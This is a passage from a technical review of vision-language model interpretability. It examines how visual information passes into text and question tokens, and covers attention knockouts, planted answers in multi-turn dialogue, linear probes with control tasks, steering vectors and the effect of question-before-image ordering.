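The image-KV swaps agree with this. Swapping in a recoloured image moved answers towards the new count only when the swap came before the model had named the colours. After that, swapping produced no observed increase in answers giving the new count on the same 79 images. This adds to the knockout result because the model could still attend to the new colours, but its answers no longer reflected them.

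The late block differs from the early one in its position in the answer as well as in the written colours. By that point the model's count may already be fixed, so Osaka and colleagues don't claim that writing the colours caused the change. They placed the blocks using a rule that used the true colours. They had developed this rule on the same images, and no independent annotator checked it. They ran this comparison only on drawings of shapes and only with Qwen2.5-VL-32B.

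The experiment by Chen and colleagues helps with the question of cause because the researchers chose which fact the reply would contain, so the difference can't come from an answer the model had already reached. Their questions asked only for the fact itself, though, while the counting task requires a further step. Together, the two studies make it likely that written facts replace the image for later reasoning. But Osaka and colleagues also found that the same opening words left the model more dependent on the image if the question's tokens had been unable to attend to it, so the written words aren't the only factor.

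### "The left mug" and "the red mug"

Suppose the user writes "mine is the one with the chip", and the assistant replies either "The left mug, got it" or "The red mug, got it". Both replies are correct and equally long, but the first leaves out the mug's color and the second leaves out its position. The table shows where the model could find the answer to each later question.

| Later question | After "the left mug" | After "the red mug" |
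|---|---|---|
| What colour is mine? | photo | reply |
| Which side is mine on? | reply | photo |
| What colour is the other one? | photo | photo |
| Which side is the other one on? | reply, by elimination | photo |

The last row assumes that the model knows there are only two mugs. Otherwise "the left mug" wouldn't settle where the other one is.

If an image-KV swap exchanges the mugs' colours, the answer to "what colour is mine?" should change to green if the user earlier called their mug "the left mug", but stay red if they called it "the red mug".

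The answer to "which side is mine on?" is less predictable after the assistant has said "the red mug". In the swapped photo, the chipped mug is still on the left, but the red one is now on the right. If the model answers "left", it has probably searched for the chip or reused the mug's old position. If it answers "right", it has used the assistant's word "red" to find the mug again. The earlier reply would then have changed how the model identifies the mug, as well as supplying a fact about it.

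### When the earlier words are wrong

A model that reads earlier replies instead of the image can also repeat mistakes in them. *The Cost of Conversation* (Suresh, Sonale and colleagues, 2026) measured this on videos whose frames stayed in the prompt throughout. In a typical task, the user is thinking of an object in the video and gives one clue per turn. The model replies after each clue, so it may commit to a guess before it has enough information.

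Across 18 models, accuracy with one clue per turn averaged 75.2% of the accuracy with a single message containing everything in ordinary prose. When one message contained the clues as a list, accuracy was 97.0% of the prose level, so the list format explains little of the loss.

To measure how much the earlier replies contributed, the researchers edited the conversation history given to six models on 3,218 questions. The table shows accuracy in percent.

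| Model | Own replies kept | Own replies deleted | Wrong answer planted | Right answer planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 44.6 | 50.8 | 15.7 | 92.7 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 35.1 | 45.1 | 17.6 | 78.8 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 40.4 | 52.5 | 23.2 | 70.7 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 22.4 | 24.8 | 5.9 | 90.5 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 20.8 | 27.1 | 8.9 | 76.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.2 | 53.8 | 46.0 | 59.1 |

An answer planted in an earlier turn strongly affected the five open-weight models, whether it was right or wrong. It affected GPT-4.1 much less in both cases. The models that gained most from a correct answer were misled no less by a wrong one, though they could have checked either against the video.

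Deleting the model's own replies from the history helped all six models, but it recovered only part of the loss. Repeating the whole question in the last turn raised scores by 1.6 to 11.7 points, which suggests that spreading the clues over several turns also hurts performance. Replacing each reply with "Noted." improved four models but lowered Kimi-VL-A3B's score from 20.8% to 7.9%.

Suresh and colleagues also greyed out the frames that contained the evidence and compared this with greying out the same number of other frames. Losing the evidence lowered accuracy much less when the model's earlier replies were in the history than when all the clues came in one message. Deleting the replies made all seven models in this test more sensitive to the evidence again. Part of the first difference may arise because accuracy that starts lower has less room to fall.

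The wrong statement can also come from the user. In the benchmark from *MM-Snowball* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the third question of each six-turn dialogue presupposes something that isn't in the photo. The fourth refers to that thing with a pronoun such as "it", which therefore has an antecedent in the conversation but no referent in the image. The fifth asks for a conclusion based on the missing thing.

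Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy fell from 51% on the third question to 14% on the fourth and 5% on the fifth. It rose to 72% in the sixth turn, when the user asked the model to look closely at the image again. Kimi K2.5 stayed between 59% and 65% on the third to fifth questions, and GPT-5 between 47% and 52%, so not all VLMs have this weakness.

The type of question changes with each turn, so the fall from 51% to 5% doesn't measure the effect of the false premise alone. The request in the sixth turn also hints that something was wrong, but the recovery still shows that the image was usable. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the growing text suppresses visual information that the model still has. The scores fit this conclusion but don't show what happens inside the model.

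A model that goes along with a wrong description may still have identified the right object. If a user asks "is my blue mug clean?" and the image shows a red mug, the model might answer about the red mug without correcting the colour. *FPCO-Dialog* (2026), a benchmark that repeats the same wrong description from the fourth to the tenth turn, therefore distinguishes between correcting the user and cooperating with the question.

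Old statements seem easier to override in a new turn than within one continuous answer. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, let models reason about an image, then replaced it with a similar one that had a different correct answer. They kept the old reasoning and added a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again". The model then continued from the new image and the old text. Unlike in an image-KV swap, only the text still contained information about the old image.

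Those words alone often produced the wrong answer. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking's accuracy fell from 88.8% to 34.1%, but it was 85.4% when a user asked for the check in a new turn. The 8B version's accuracy fell from 76.0% to 36.6%, and was 67.5% with the new turn. Doubling the attention weights on the image during the continuous answer raised the 8B model's accuracy from 36.6% to 54.8%, so too little attention to the image was part of the problem.

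The recovery followed an explicit request to look again. An ordinary follow-up question such as "What colour is mine?" contains no such request, so these results don't show that it would lead the assistant to correct an earlier mistake about the mug's colour.

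## Visual information held in the states of question tokens

When the user asks "what colour is mine?", the states of the question's tokens may already contain "red" by the time the model starts its answer. The model can then use those states to answer correctly, even when its answer tokens can't attend to the image.

### From the image into the words that follow it

Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, found that instruction tokens can pass visual information to the generated text. They used a single instruction, "describe the image", and blocked InternVL2-76B's generated tokens from attending to the image in every layer. The model could still describe the main contents of photos, because the instruction's tokens had already taken in information about them. For a photo of a cat in a bathroom sink, it mentioned the cat and the sink but left out the tap and the toothpaste.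 Across 80 photos, the objects it named matched those in its normal descriptions with an F1 score of 0.4. The practical maximum was about 0.8 because the method of comparing the two lists was imprecise.

They also blocked the instruction's tokens from attending to the image, but still let the generated tokens attend to it. The score fell to zero. In the examples, the model apologised that it couldn't describe images, so it seems to have stopped treating the prompt as one that contained a picture. This failure is more drastic than losing the details, so the result doesn't show that every detail normally passes through the instruction.

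Zhang, Yadav and colleagues, in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, traced how visual information moves through the layers of four LLaVA models. They asked single questions about photos and blocked attention in a few layers at a time. General information about the whole image moved into the question's tokens in the lower layers, and information about the objects in the question moved there in the middle layers. The higher layers passed the result to the last token of the prompt.

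Some words hold more visual information than others. *From Vision to Language* (Testa, Wong and colleagues, 2026) gave two VLMs a video and two descriptions that differed in one detail, and asked which was correct. Blocking attention to the video from every token of the user's message changed 19–26% of the models' choices. Blocking it from only the instruction "Choose the correct description" changed 5–9%, and blocking it from the assistant's tokens changed 3–8%. Within the descriptions, nouns were consistently among the words that mattered most. In the mug conversation, "the one on the left" is therefore more likely to carry visual information than "got it".

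In *How Vision Becomes Language*, Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026) estimated how much information about the answer each kind of token holds. At the last layer of two LLaVA models, about 82% of that information was available only from the text states and about 6% only from the image states. But they first averaged all image tokens into one vector, which would blend separate objects such as two mugs, so the 6% is probably too low for questions about one particular object.

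### Different routes for different tasks

In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) compared the text-mediated path with direct image access on three kinds of single question, all with one-word answers: what an object was (recognition), where one object stood relative to another (relation), and where in the picture an object was (localisation). The main results come from Qwen3-VL-4B, tested on drawings of coloured shapes and on photos.

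To find which route the model normally uses, the researchers made the two routes carry information about different pictures. They gave the model a question about one picture, but at every layer they replaced the states of the question's tokens with states from a run with the same wording and a different picture. The table shows how often the answer matched the picture used to produce the replacement states instead of the picture in the image tokens.

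| Task | Drawings | Photos |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 0% | 3.3% |
| Relations | 98.0% | 91.4% |
| Localisation | 0% | 89.9% |

The model identified objects directly from the image tokens and took relations from the text. For localisation, the route depended on the type of picture, perhaps because the model must first find the object in a busy photo. Listing the permitted answers in the prompt shifted recognition towards the text-mediated path, but rewording the question without changing the task made no difference. Testa and colleagues' result may explain this shift, since the listed answers are nouns that can collect visual information.

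The question tokens' states held enough visual information to answer most questions, even though this route lost the comparison above. Salazar and colleagues replaced the picture with random noise and gave the question tokens the states they had when the model saw the real picture. The model then chose the correct answer from the options for every drawing, and for 82% of recognition, 95% of relation and 96% of localisation questions about photos. With no image, its accuracy on photos was between 10% and 26%.

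They also ran attention knockouts in all layers. This table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Task | Last token can't attend to image | Question can't attend to image | Last token can't attend to question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition, drawings | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Relations, drawings | 0.0 | −10.5 | 0.0 |
| Localisation, drawings | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Recognition, photos | +1.4 | −2.7 | +2.1 |
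| Relations, photos | −1.5 | −34.9 | −1.5 |
| Localisation, photos | +3.6 | −18.3 | −1.6 |

The patching test suggests that the model can read objects directly from the image and does so when its usual route is blocked, although the first column alone would suggest that it never does. Salazar and colleagues therefore distinguish what a model can do from what it normally does. The researchers didn't block the formatting tokens around the question, so these may have passed the information on, which would similarly explain the small losses in the last column.

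The patching test shows which source determines the answer when the two disagree, but in an ordinary run they agree and both may contribute. The researchers also tested only questions that named their objects, without any earlier turn. For a question like "what colour is mine?", the model might use direct access once it knows which mug is meant, because identifying a given mug's colour is closer to recognition than to judging a spatial relation.

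### Answering at once or step by step

The form of the answer also affects the route that visual information takes. Osaka and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL-32B to count objects and either give only the number or reason first in up to 120 words. One test used drawings with a single question. In the other, the user had sent photos in an earlier turn and the assistant had replied "Ready."

When the model answered immediately, blocking the answer's tokens from the image made no observed difference. Blocking the question's tokens from the image lowered accuracy if the block began before about layer 44 of 64 for drawings or layer 24 for photos. The model had apparently gathered the visual information it needed while processing the question. The photo came a turn earlier, so this is evidence from a real conversation, although the count concerned only the current question.

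When the model answered step by step, blocking the answer's tokens from attending to the image lowered accuracy in both tests, even though the question's tokens could attend to it. On drawings, the loss was about two thirds as large when the block began after 32 answer tokens instead of after one, and it was small when the block began after 64. On photos, there was no loss when the block began after 32 tokens.

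In a control that helps explain the contrast, the researchers kept the instruction to reason step by step but started the reply with "Answer:", so the model had to give the number at once. Blocking the answer's tokens from the image then did no harm. The question's states were therefore enough for an immediate answer under the same instruction, and the model needed the image again only when it wrote out its reasoning. Reasoning didn't make it more accurate on the photos, and with the image blocked, the step-by-step answers were worse than ordinary immediate ones.

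InternVL3-14B showed the same contrast on drawings. The two formats also differ in length, so the experiment doesn't show which part of writing a longer answer creates the dependence. A model that has to describe three objects as it answers needs more details than one that only outputs "2".

### The same 64 tokens with different states

If the question's tokens hold visual information, two runs with identical text can depend on the image to different degrees. Osaka and colleagues tested this in their two-turn counting task with the label-only reply, which omits the colours.

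The researchers fed the model the first 64 tokens of an answer twice, once with the question's tokens able to attend to the image and once with them blocked from doing so. Each time, the model recomputed its states and continued freely from token 65, with the image either available or blocked. They did this for 100 images, using openings from answers written under each of the two conditions.

| Question's tokens when the opening was written | Question's tokens in the replay | Accuracy, image available | Accuracy, image blocked from token 65 | Loss |
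|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could attend | Can attend | 87% | 81% | 6 |
| Could attend | Blocked | 80% | 66% | 14 |
| Blocked | Can attend | 83% | 67% | 16 |
| Blocked | Blocked | 69% | 33% | 36 |

With the same visible text, the loss was larger when the question's tokens had been blocked, by 8 points in the first pair of rows (95% interval 1 to 15) and 20 points in the second (9 to 31).

The third row gives the best evidence about information the openings had not stated. None of those openings named enough colours to settle the count, although some may have named one of the two that the model needed. Yet accuracy was 67% with the image unavailable for the rest of the answer, about twice the accuracy of always giving the same number. The missing colours must have come from text states that already held information from the image. The fourth row shows that the question's tokens were essential,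 because accuracy fell to the level of guessing when they could not attend to the image, even though the 64 opening tokens could.

The first turn's text could also attend to the image in every run, but this didn't prevent the poor result in the fourth row either. Its states apparently didn't supply the colours needed for the second question. The evidence for this inference is weaker than it looks from the numbers, because the blocked model often repeated the same mistake. In 43 of its 67 errors, it stated that only the object from the first question was present. It may have repeated this mistake while leaving some available visual information unused. In InternVL3, access at the question made a difference only when the block began at the start of the answer, and the replay result hasn't been established for that model.

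### Sixteen questions about one image

The replay concerns the question the model is currently answering. *Read Together, Answer Apart* tests whether the tokens of one question can help the model answer another. The researchers wrote 1,597 short questions about 100 detailed photos, with up to 16 questions per photo. They gave the questions to 22 open-weight VLMs, both one at a time and together. They call asking them together "co-asking".

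The co-asked questions share one prompt, with the image first, then all the questions, then all the answers. In a chat with alternating turns, a later question can attend to the assistant's earlier answers. In this layout, the model processes all the questions before any answer exists, so whatever one question's states gain from another can't come from an earlier answer.

The researchers compared each answer with the same model's answer to the question alone. When the questions came together, every model corrected between 15.4% and 29.8% of its errors (the repair rate). Every model also got some questions wrong that it had answered correctly alone. This damage rate ranged from 4.7% for the strongest model to 30.8% for one of the weakest. The two effects partly cancel out, so the change in total accuracy ranged from −12.0 to +6.3 points.

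Any change to a prompt will flip some answers, including some from wrong to right. The researchers therefore replaced the earlier questions with others of similar length. The table pools the results from all 22 models and leaves out the first question in each prompt.

| Earlier questions | Errors repaired | Correct answers damaged |
|---|---|---|
| About the same image | 22.3% | 14.4% |
| Text puzzles, such as arithmetic | 15.7% | 15.6% |
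| About another image, not shown | 13.7% | 28.3% |

Most of the repair also occurs with text puzzles, so only about 6.6 of the 22.3 points are specific to questions about the same scene. But same-image questions repaired more errors than text puzzles in all 22 models, and more than questions about another image in 20 of them.

Repair also rose with the number of earlier questions, from 20.3% at questions 2–5 to 23.9% at questions 11–16, whereas with text puzzles it fell from 17.3% to 14.5%. Even when no earlier question had asked about the same part of the image, repair rose from 18.6% to 22.5%. A question about one part of an image may therefore help a model answer a later question about another part.

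Some of the damage happens later, while the model writes its answers. The first question can't attend to the others, because they come after it, but its answer can. Across 14 models, preventing answers to the first question from attending to the other questions cut the cases of damage in those answers from 127 to 61. The method that gives the paper its title applies this block to every answer but still lets each question attend to earlier questions. It raised average accuracy from 60.2% to 62.0%, which is still below the 62.8% for questions asked alone. Co-asking is therefore useful for studying how questions affect each other, but on average it doesn't improve answers.

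### Blocking the earlier questions from the image

To see whether earlier questions help a model find things, the researchers measured attention at the last token of each question. For every layer, they divided the attention to the target's box by the attention to boxes of the same size elsewhere, then averaged over layers:

$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\ell=1}^{N} \frac{\bar{A}_\ell(\text{target})}{\bar{A}_\ell(\text{random box})}$$

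Here *N* is the number of layers, and each *Ā* is an average over questions. The ratio of *R* to its value when the question is asked alone is 1 if the earlier questions make no difference. With questions about the same image, this ratio ranged from 1.01 to 1.55 across all 14 models where it could be measured.

The wording of the earlier questions alone might lead the model to attend more to the target, even if their tokens passed on nothing from the image. To test this, the researchers blocked the earlier questions' tokens from attending to the image, while the current question could still attend to both the image and the earlier questions. They kept the text of the earlier answers fixed and, in both runs, used the method that separates the answers from the other questions. The runs differed only in whether the earlier questions' tokens could attend to the image.

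Accuracy fell in all 14 models, by 1.77 percentage points over 20,797 answers. The table shows six of them.

| Model | Attention ratio, same-image questions | Attention ratio, text puzzles | Attention ratio, earlier questions blocked from image | Accuracy change from the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.07 | 0.97 | 0.98 | −3.62 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 1.11 | 0.97 | 1.01 | −4.05 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.23 | 1.06 | 1.09 | −1.74 |
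| Gemma-4-31B | 1.34 | 1.27 | 1.29 | −2.48 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 1.55 | 1.36 | 1.53 | −0.74 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.97 | −0.62 |

The average loss is small, and in the least affected model, Gemma-4-E4B, the loss of 0.07 points is a single answer. But the direction held for every model when the researchers pooled three random question orders, with an average loss of 1.63 points. It also held on screenshots of web pages, where the loss was 2.87 points. The loss grew with the number of earlier questions, from 1.06 points at questions 2–5 to 2.56 at questions 11–16.

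Adding earlier questions corrected some answers that were wrong when the question was asked alone. The block made 24.6% of these answers wrong again. The rest stayed correct, so reading the image is only part of how earlier questions help.

The attention figures are less uniform than the accuracy figures. Text puzzles also raised the ratio considerably in the Gemma models, which means much of the increase there is unrelated to the scene. Gemma-4-E2B had the largest ratio, and the block hardly changed it.

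The researchers also blocked a few layers at a time. In most models, the block did the most harm around the middle layers, between 30% and 64% of the way through the network. At its most harmful position, it undid 13.8–33.8% of the sampled repairs but spoiled at most 6.3% of the answers that had been right in both settings. General disturbance is an unlikely explanation for this difference, because a block in the last third of the layers undid at most 5% of the repairs. The difference alone would not rule it out, since repaired answers are probably less certain to begin with and therefore easier to disrupt.

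The layers where attention to the target dropped most began 3 to 11 layers after the most harmful position. Qwen3-VL-8B adds visual information to the tokens of earlier questions mainly in layers 12–17, then uses it to find the current question's target in layers 18–23. These layers overlap with those of the binding heads that connect a word to a panel in the same model.

### Do unspoken facts leave a trace?

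These results seem to conflict with an experiment by Chen and colleagues. In that experiment, a reply that stated one fact about an image left no usable trace of a second, unstated fact. If text tokens take in unstated visual information, the reply should have left a trace of the second fact too.

The results differ partly because Chen and colleagues tested only text that came before the question. In Salazar and colleagues' noise test and in the replay, the information was in the tokens of the current question or after it, when the model already had information about what to look for. When the model processes "the red one, got it", the text gives no indication that the next question will be about the other mug.

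A test by Kaduri and colleagues fits this explanation. They had InternVL2-76B process an image with the prompt "describe the image", then asked it new yes-or-no questions. From the first pass, the model could use only the states of the instruction tokens, the 2% of image tokens that had received the most attention, or both. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Questions about | Full image | Instruction only | 2% of image tokens only | Both |
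|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence of an object | 98.3% | 56.7% | 65.0% | 85.0% |
| Count | 81.7% | 46.7% | 56.7% | 78.3% |
| Colour | 86.7% | 46.7% | 50.0% | 70.0% |
| Position | 80.0% | 53.3% | 56.7% | 68.3% |
| Type of scene | 83.5% | 73.5% | 80.5% | 80.3% |
| Artwork | 86.9% | 72.5% | 78.0% | 83.5% |

The states of the instruction tokens alone helped somewhat with recognising a scene or an artwork, but were nearly useless for colours and counts. They kept the gist of the image but not the specific facts needed to answer a later question, which agrees with Chen and colleagues.

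Timing can't be the whole explanation, though, because the earlier questions in the co-asking experiment also came before the question they helped. But in that experiment, the current question could still attend to the image, so earlier states could be useful even if they only helped the model find the right object. Chen and colleagues' test would have missed such states.

The colour row in Kaduri and colleagues' results suggests the same thing. Neither the instruction's states nor the few image tokens alone did better than guessing, but together they reached 70%. The text states seem to have helped the model use the image tokens without containing the colours themselves. The evidence is thin, with only 60 colour questions. Removing either part also leaves the prompt incomplete, which may itself cause errors.

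There may be a hint of this in Chen and colleagues' own result, where the interaction for the unstated fact was slightly negative. If it follows the same convention as their other interaction scores, the image was a little more useful later when the reply's tokens had been able to attend to it. This would fit with those tokens helping the model find things in the image, because a stored copy would make the image less useful. The effect is small, and the researchers don't interpret it this way.

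The choice of outcome measure can also make findings seem to conflict when they don't. In Salazar and colleagues' noise test, the localisation questions about drawings scored only 0.08 on a scale based on the probability of the right answer, yet the model ranked the right answer first among the permitted ones every time. The score was low because the model often favoured "center", which wasn't on the list. Chen and colleagues instead compared the right answer with one particular wrong answer, and a measure of that kind would have detected the difference between the two.

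Chen and colleagues' test also seems sensitive enough. Their study and the co-asking study both used Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In the co-asking study, blocking the earlier questions from the image reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 0.20 on a log-probability scale. The margins in the two studies aren't identical, but the 95% interval for Chen and colleagues' interaction is entirely negative, which excludes a positive trace of that size.

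The most likely way to reconcile these findings is that the states of text tokens hold specific unstated facts about the image mainly for the current question, while those of earlier text hold a general impression of the image and some information that helps the model find things in it. Chen and colleagues looked for traces of visual information in replies, whereas the co-asking study looked at questions. The effect of this difference is untested, but a question about the mugs may lead the model to store more information from the photo in its tokens than a statement would.

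A test in a real conversation could block access to the photo at two points. Suppose the user asks "is anything else on the table?", the assistant replies "No", and the user then asks "what colour is mine?" A researcher would block the first question's tokens from the photo in half of the runs and, independently, block all tokens after the assistant's reply from the photo in half. If the first question only helps the model find the mug, the first block should matter only when the later tokens still have access to the photo. If the first question's tokens stored the colour, the first block should matter most when the later tokens have no access. If the first block never matters, the benefit of co-asking doesn't carry over to separate turns.

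## How earlier text changes the encoding of a later image

In the mug conversation so far, the photo came before the user's words, so the causal mask kept the image tokens from attending to them. If the user instead writes "mine is the one on the left" in the first turn and sends the photo in the second, every image token can attend to that sentence. The left mug's tokens could then encode that the mug is the user's before anyone asks a question.

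Liu and colleagues, who had used image value vectors to find objects, ran an early test of whether putting a caption before each picture would help. The caption raised the best score on RefCOCO slightly, from 64.8 to 65.3, while an unrelated sentence lowered it to 64.4. The largest gain came on photos of motorways at night, where a correct description of the time and place raised the score from 63.4 to 68.2 and a wrong one lowered it to 62.1. The content of the text therefore mattered, but these scores don't show what had changed in the image tokens.

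### How a linear probe works

To find out whether image tokens mark the object that the text refers to, a researcher can train a linear probe:

1. **Collect states.** The model reads many prompts in which text comes before an image. The researcher saves the residual stream at each object's image tokens, at one layer.
2. **Label them.** An object gets the label 1 if the text refers to it and 0 if not. With equal numbers of both, guessing gives 50%.
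3. **Train on some of the examples.** From a state *h*, the probe computes *p* = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*), where σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* until *p* is close to the labels.
4. **Test on the others.** A state contains thousands of numbers, so with 1,000 examples a probe can usually fit any labels, even random ones. Only its accuracy on new scenes shows whether it has found a general pattern.
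5. **Repeat for every layer.** The resulting curve shows where in the network a linear probe can read the label.

The model may still not use the information that the probe reads. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, points out that a state can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses. *Before the Choice* (2026) cites a 2021 study by Ravichander and colleagues in which probes scored highly on properties that the model didn't need for its task. A low score is also ambiguous, because the state may contain the information in a form that a linear probe can't read.

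### Control tasks

A probe can also score well by memorising. To test for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to read each word's part of speech from the representations of ELMo, an older text model. They also trained probes on a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary had a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn such labels only by memorising them word by word. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

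| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally accurate, but the second could have learned almost any labelling, so its score is weaker evidence about ELMo. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can even reverse their order. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). A plot of accuracy alone can therefore put the peak at the wrong layer.

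The same check works for VLMs. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) assigned a random answer letter to each question in a visual search benchmark. At the position just before the model's answer, probes for the real answer beat probes for the random letter by more than 25 points. At another position, where the model feeds one of its own states back in as input, the difference was under 10 points.

Testing with random labels doesn't reveal every shortcut. If the user's mug stands on the left in most training photos, a probe may learn to detect "left" instead of "the user's". *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addressed a similar problem in text models, where the label depended partly on a state's position in a chain of reasoning. The researchers shuffled the real labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels.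 All 50 of the real probes in their main analysis beat these controls, so they had detected more than position. A researcher could similarly shuffle the labels among mugs on the same side.

### A mark on the object in question

Song and colleagues applied probes to Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B. They gave the models a question followed by a drawing, both in a single prompt. Each drawing contained three objects with different colours and shapes, and each object covered a square of 4×4 image tokens.

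| Task | Example of a question | Referent |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | "How many shapes are red in the image?" | any red object |
| Yes or no | "Is there a circle shape in the image?" | any circle |
| Spatial | "What shapes are above the green square?" | the one object above it |

For each task and layer, a probe was trained on the joined states of an object's 16 tokens, using 1,000 images per task. In Qwen2.5-VL, probe accuracy was near 50% in the early layers and peaked in the middle to late layers.

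They then kept the drawings and labels but replaced the questions with control prompts. The first was empty, the second described all three objects, and the third described three objects that weren't in the picture. Probes trained on these runs performed at chance in every layer. This was expected because none of the control prompts singles out the referent, but it confirms that the probes couldn't predict the labels from the drawings alone.

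The controls don't show whether the probes detect the object the question is about or just one that matches a word in the text. In the counting and yes-or-no tasks, these are the same object, and a caption that lists all three objects can't distinguish the two explanations. The spatial task is better evidence because its question mentions the green square, which the researchers left out of the labels, but not the object above it. The probe can therefore succeed only if the model has worked out the relation.

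### Forming and adding a steering vector

To test whether the model uses this mark, Song and colleagues computed a steering vector, a direction in the space of internal states that they could add to or subtract from an object's tokens. They ran each image twice with different questions, so that the same object was the referent in one run and not in the other. As with Feng and Steinhardt's tags, the subtraction mostly cancels out the object's own features and leaves the effect of being the referent. Here is an example with invented states of only two numbers:

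| Object | State as referent | State otherwise | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red heart | (6, 6) | (4, 1) | (2, 5) |
| Green triangle | (1, 7) | (−3, 4) | (4, 3) |

The average difference is (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing by the length gives the steering vector *v* = (0.6, 0.8). Changing an object's state *h* then takes one line:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Suppose the question is how many green shapes are in a picture. The picture has one green shape and a blue cross with the state (2, −1). Adding the vector with α = 5 changes the cross's state to (5, 3). If the model relies on the mark, it should now count the cross and answer "2". Subtracting the vector from the green shape's state instead should make the model answer "0".

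The researchers did this at 15 consecutive layers, on 1,000 examples per task that Qwen2.5-VL had answered correctly. In the yes-or-no task, they tried to reverse the answer. In the spatial task, they added the vector to one object and subtracted it from another to make the model name the wrong one. About 60% of the counting answers changed as intended, as did nearly all answers in the other two tasks.

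Random vectors of the same length did worse. A strong enough random vector could still turn "1" into "0" or "yes" into "no", presumably because it damaged the object's state. Song and colleagues therefore used only strengths below the point where random vectors began to succeed. They also chose the strength and the layers using separate validation examples. The main result is therefore unlikely to come from such damage or from settings that happened to suit the test examples.

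Vectors from one task mostly worked in the others, except that vectors from the spatial task failed to transfer to counting. This suggests that the model has a fairly general way of marking which objects are relevant. Vectors from the drawings also worked on 100 photos from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. In one photo, the model had to name the objects to the left of a bottle. After the researchers moved the mark from the correct object to one on the other side, the model answered "wine glass". The researchers had selected photos with at most four objects, all of different kinds and clearly apart, so they did not test crowded scenes.

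InternVL3 gave similar results. The question pairs for Qwen2.5-VL included negations, such as "circle" and "not circle", but these pairs gave poor steering vectors in InternVL3 for counting and yes-or-no questions, so the researchers left them out. The vector in InternVL3 may therefore partly reflect that an object matches a word in the text, whether or not the question is about that object.

Steering shows that a mark at the image tokens can change the answer, but not how much the model depends on the mark in normal use, when the answer tokens can also attend to the question. According to Song and colleagues, the lower rate for counting suggests that some tasks also rely on other signals.

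### Strengthening the attribute in question

The text also changed how strongly the image tokens encoded colours and shapes, which Song and colleagues call attribute modulation. To measure it, they first ran the model on 1,000 drawings without any text. They subtracted the average state of all objects from the average state of all red objects to get a direction for "red", and did the same for every other colour and shape. Projecting an object's state onto one of these directions measures how strongly the state encodes that attribute.

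A prompt to focus on shape increased the projection onto each object's shape more than onto its colour, and a prompt to focus on colour did the reverse. The effect was stronger for shape. Text that selected an object without asking about its attributes also changed the projections. When two objects overlapped, a request to describe the one in front or the one behind increased the projections onto that object's colour and shape. Projections onto colours and shapes absent from the picture changed little.

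In the spatial task, this strengthening began several layers after probes could first identify the referent. The model may therefore identify the object first and strengthen the encoding of its attributes in later layers. If the earlier text refers to the mug on the left, for example, later layers might then encode "red" at the left mug's tokens more strongly than "green" at the right mug's tokens.

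To see whether the late changes matter, the researchers froze the states of the referent's image tokens from a chosen layer onwards. This shrank the gap between the logits for the correct answer, the referent's colour, and the other object's colour, even when the freeze began in the last layers. But freezing stops all processing at those tokens, not just the strengthening of attributes. In a more specific test, the researchers added a colour or shape direction to one object's tokens. Adding it at the referent moved the logit gap much further than adding it at the other object, so the model seems to read the attribute mainly from the referent's tokens.

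### Marked images and worse answers

Placing text before an image usually makes answers worse, although it should improve them if the text marks the right object. Abhinandan and colleagues moved the question before the image and changed nothing else. The table shows results on NaturalBench, which counts a group of related questions as correct only if the model gets all of them right.

| Model | Question before the image | Question after the image |
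|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 10.2% | 27.7% |
| InternVL3-8B | 27.6% | 35.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 27.0% | 35.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.0% | 12.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 22.6% |

Song and colleagues found the marks in the models shown in the first two rows. The image states can therefore carry useful information about the question while the model as a whole does worse.

An attention knockout in Qwen3-VL-8B suggests why. When the question came last, blocking the answer position from attending to the question lowered accuracy by 5.6 points, while blocking it from attending to the image had no effect. When the question came first, blocking attention to the question had no effect, while blocking attention to the image lowered accuracy by 9.6 points. With hundreds of image tokens between the question and the answer, the answer position no longer used the question directly and received information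 about it only through the tokens in between.

Gupta and Gandelsman (2026), in *Test-Time Training for Modality Order Consistency in Vision-Language Models*, found that InternVL2-8B's accuracy on MMStar, a benchmark of questions that require the picture, was 61.6% with the image first and 35.5% with the question first. To locate the failure, they copied the last token's state from the image-first run into the question-first run. This had little effect before layer 17 but repaired many errors from layers 18–20 onwards, so by that depth the last token in the image-first run held information that it lacked in the question-first run. Written reasoning narrows the gap but doesn't close it. On MMStar, the gap was 19.0 points in Qwen3-VL-8B and 7.2 points in its reasoning version.

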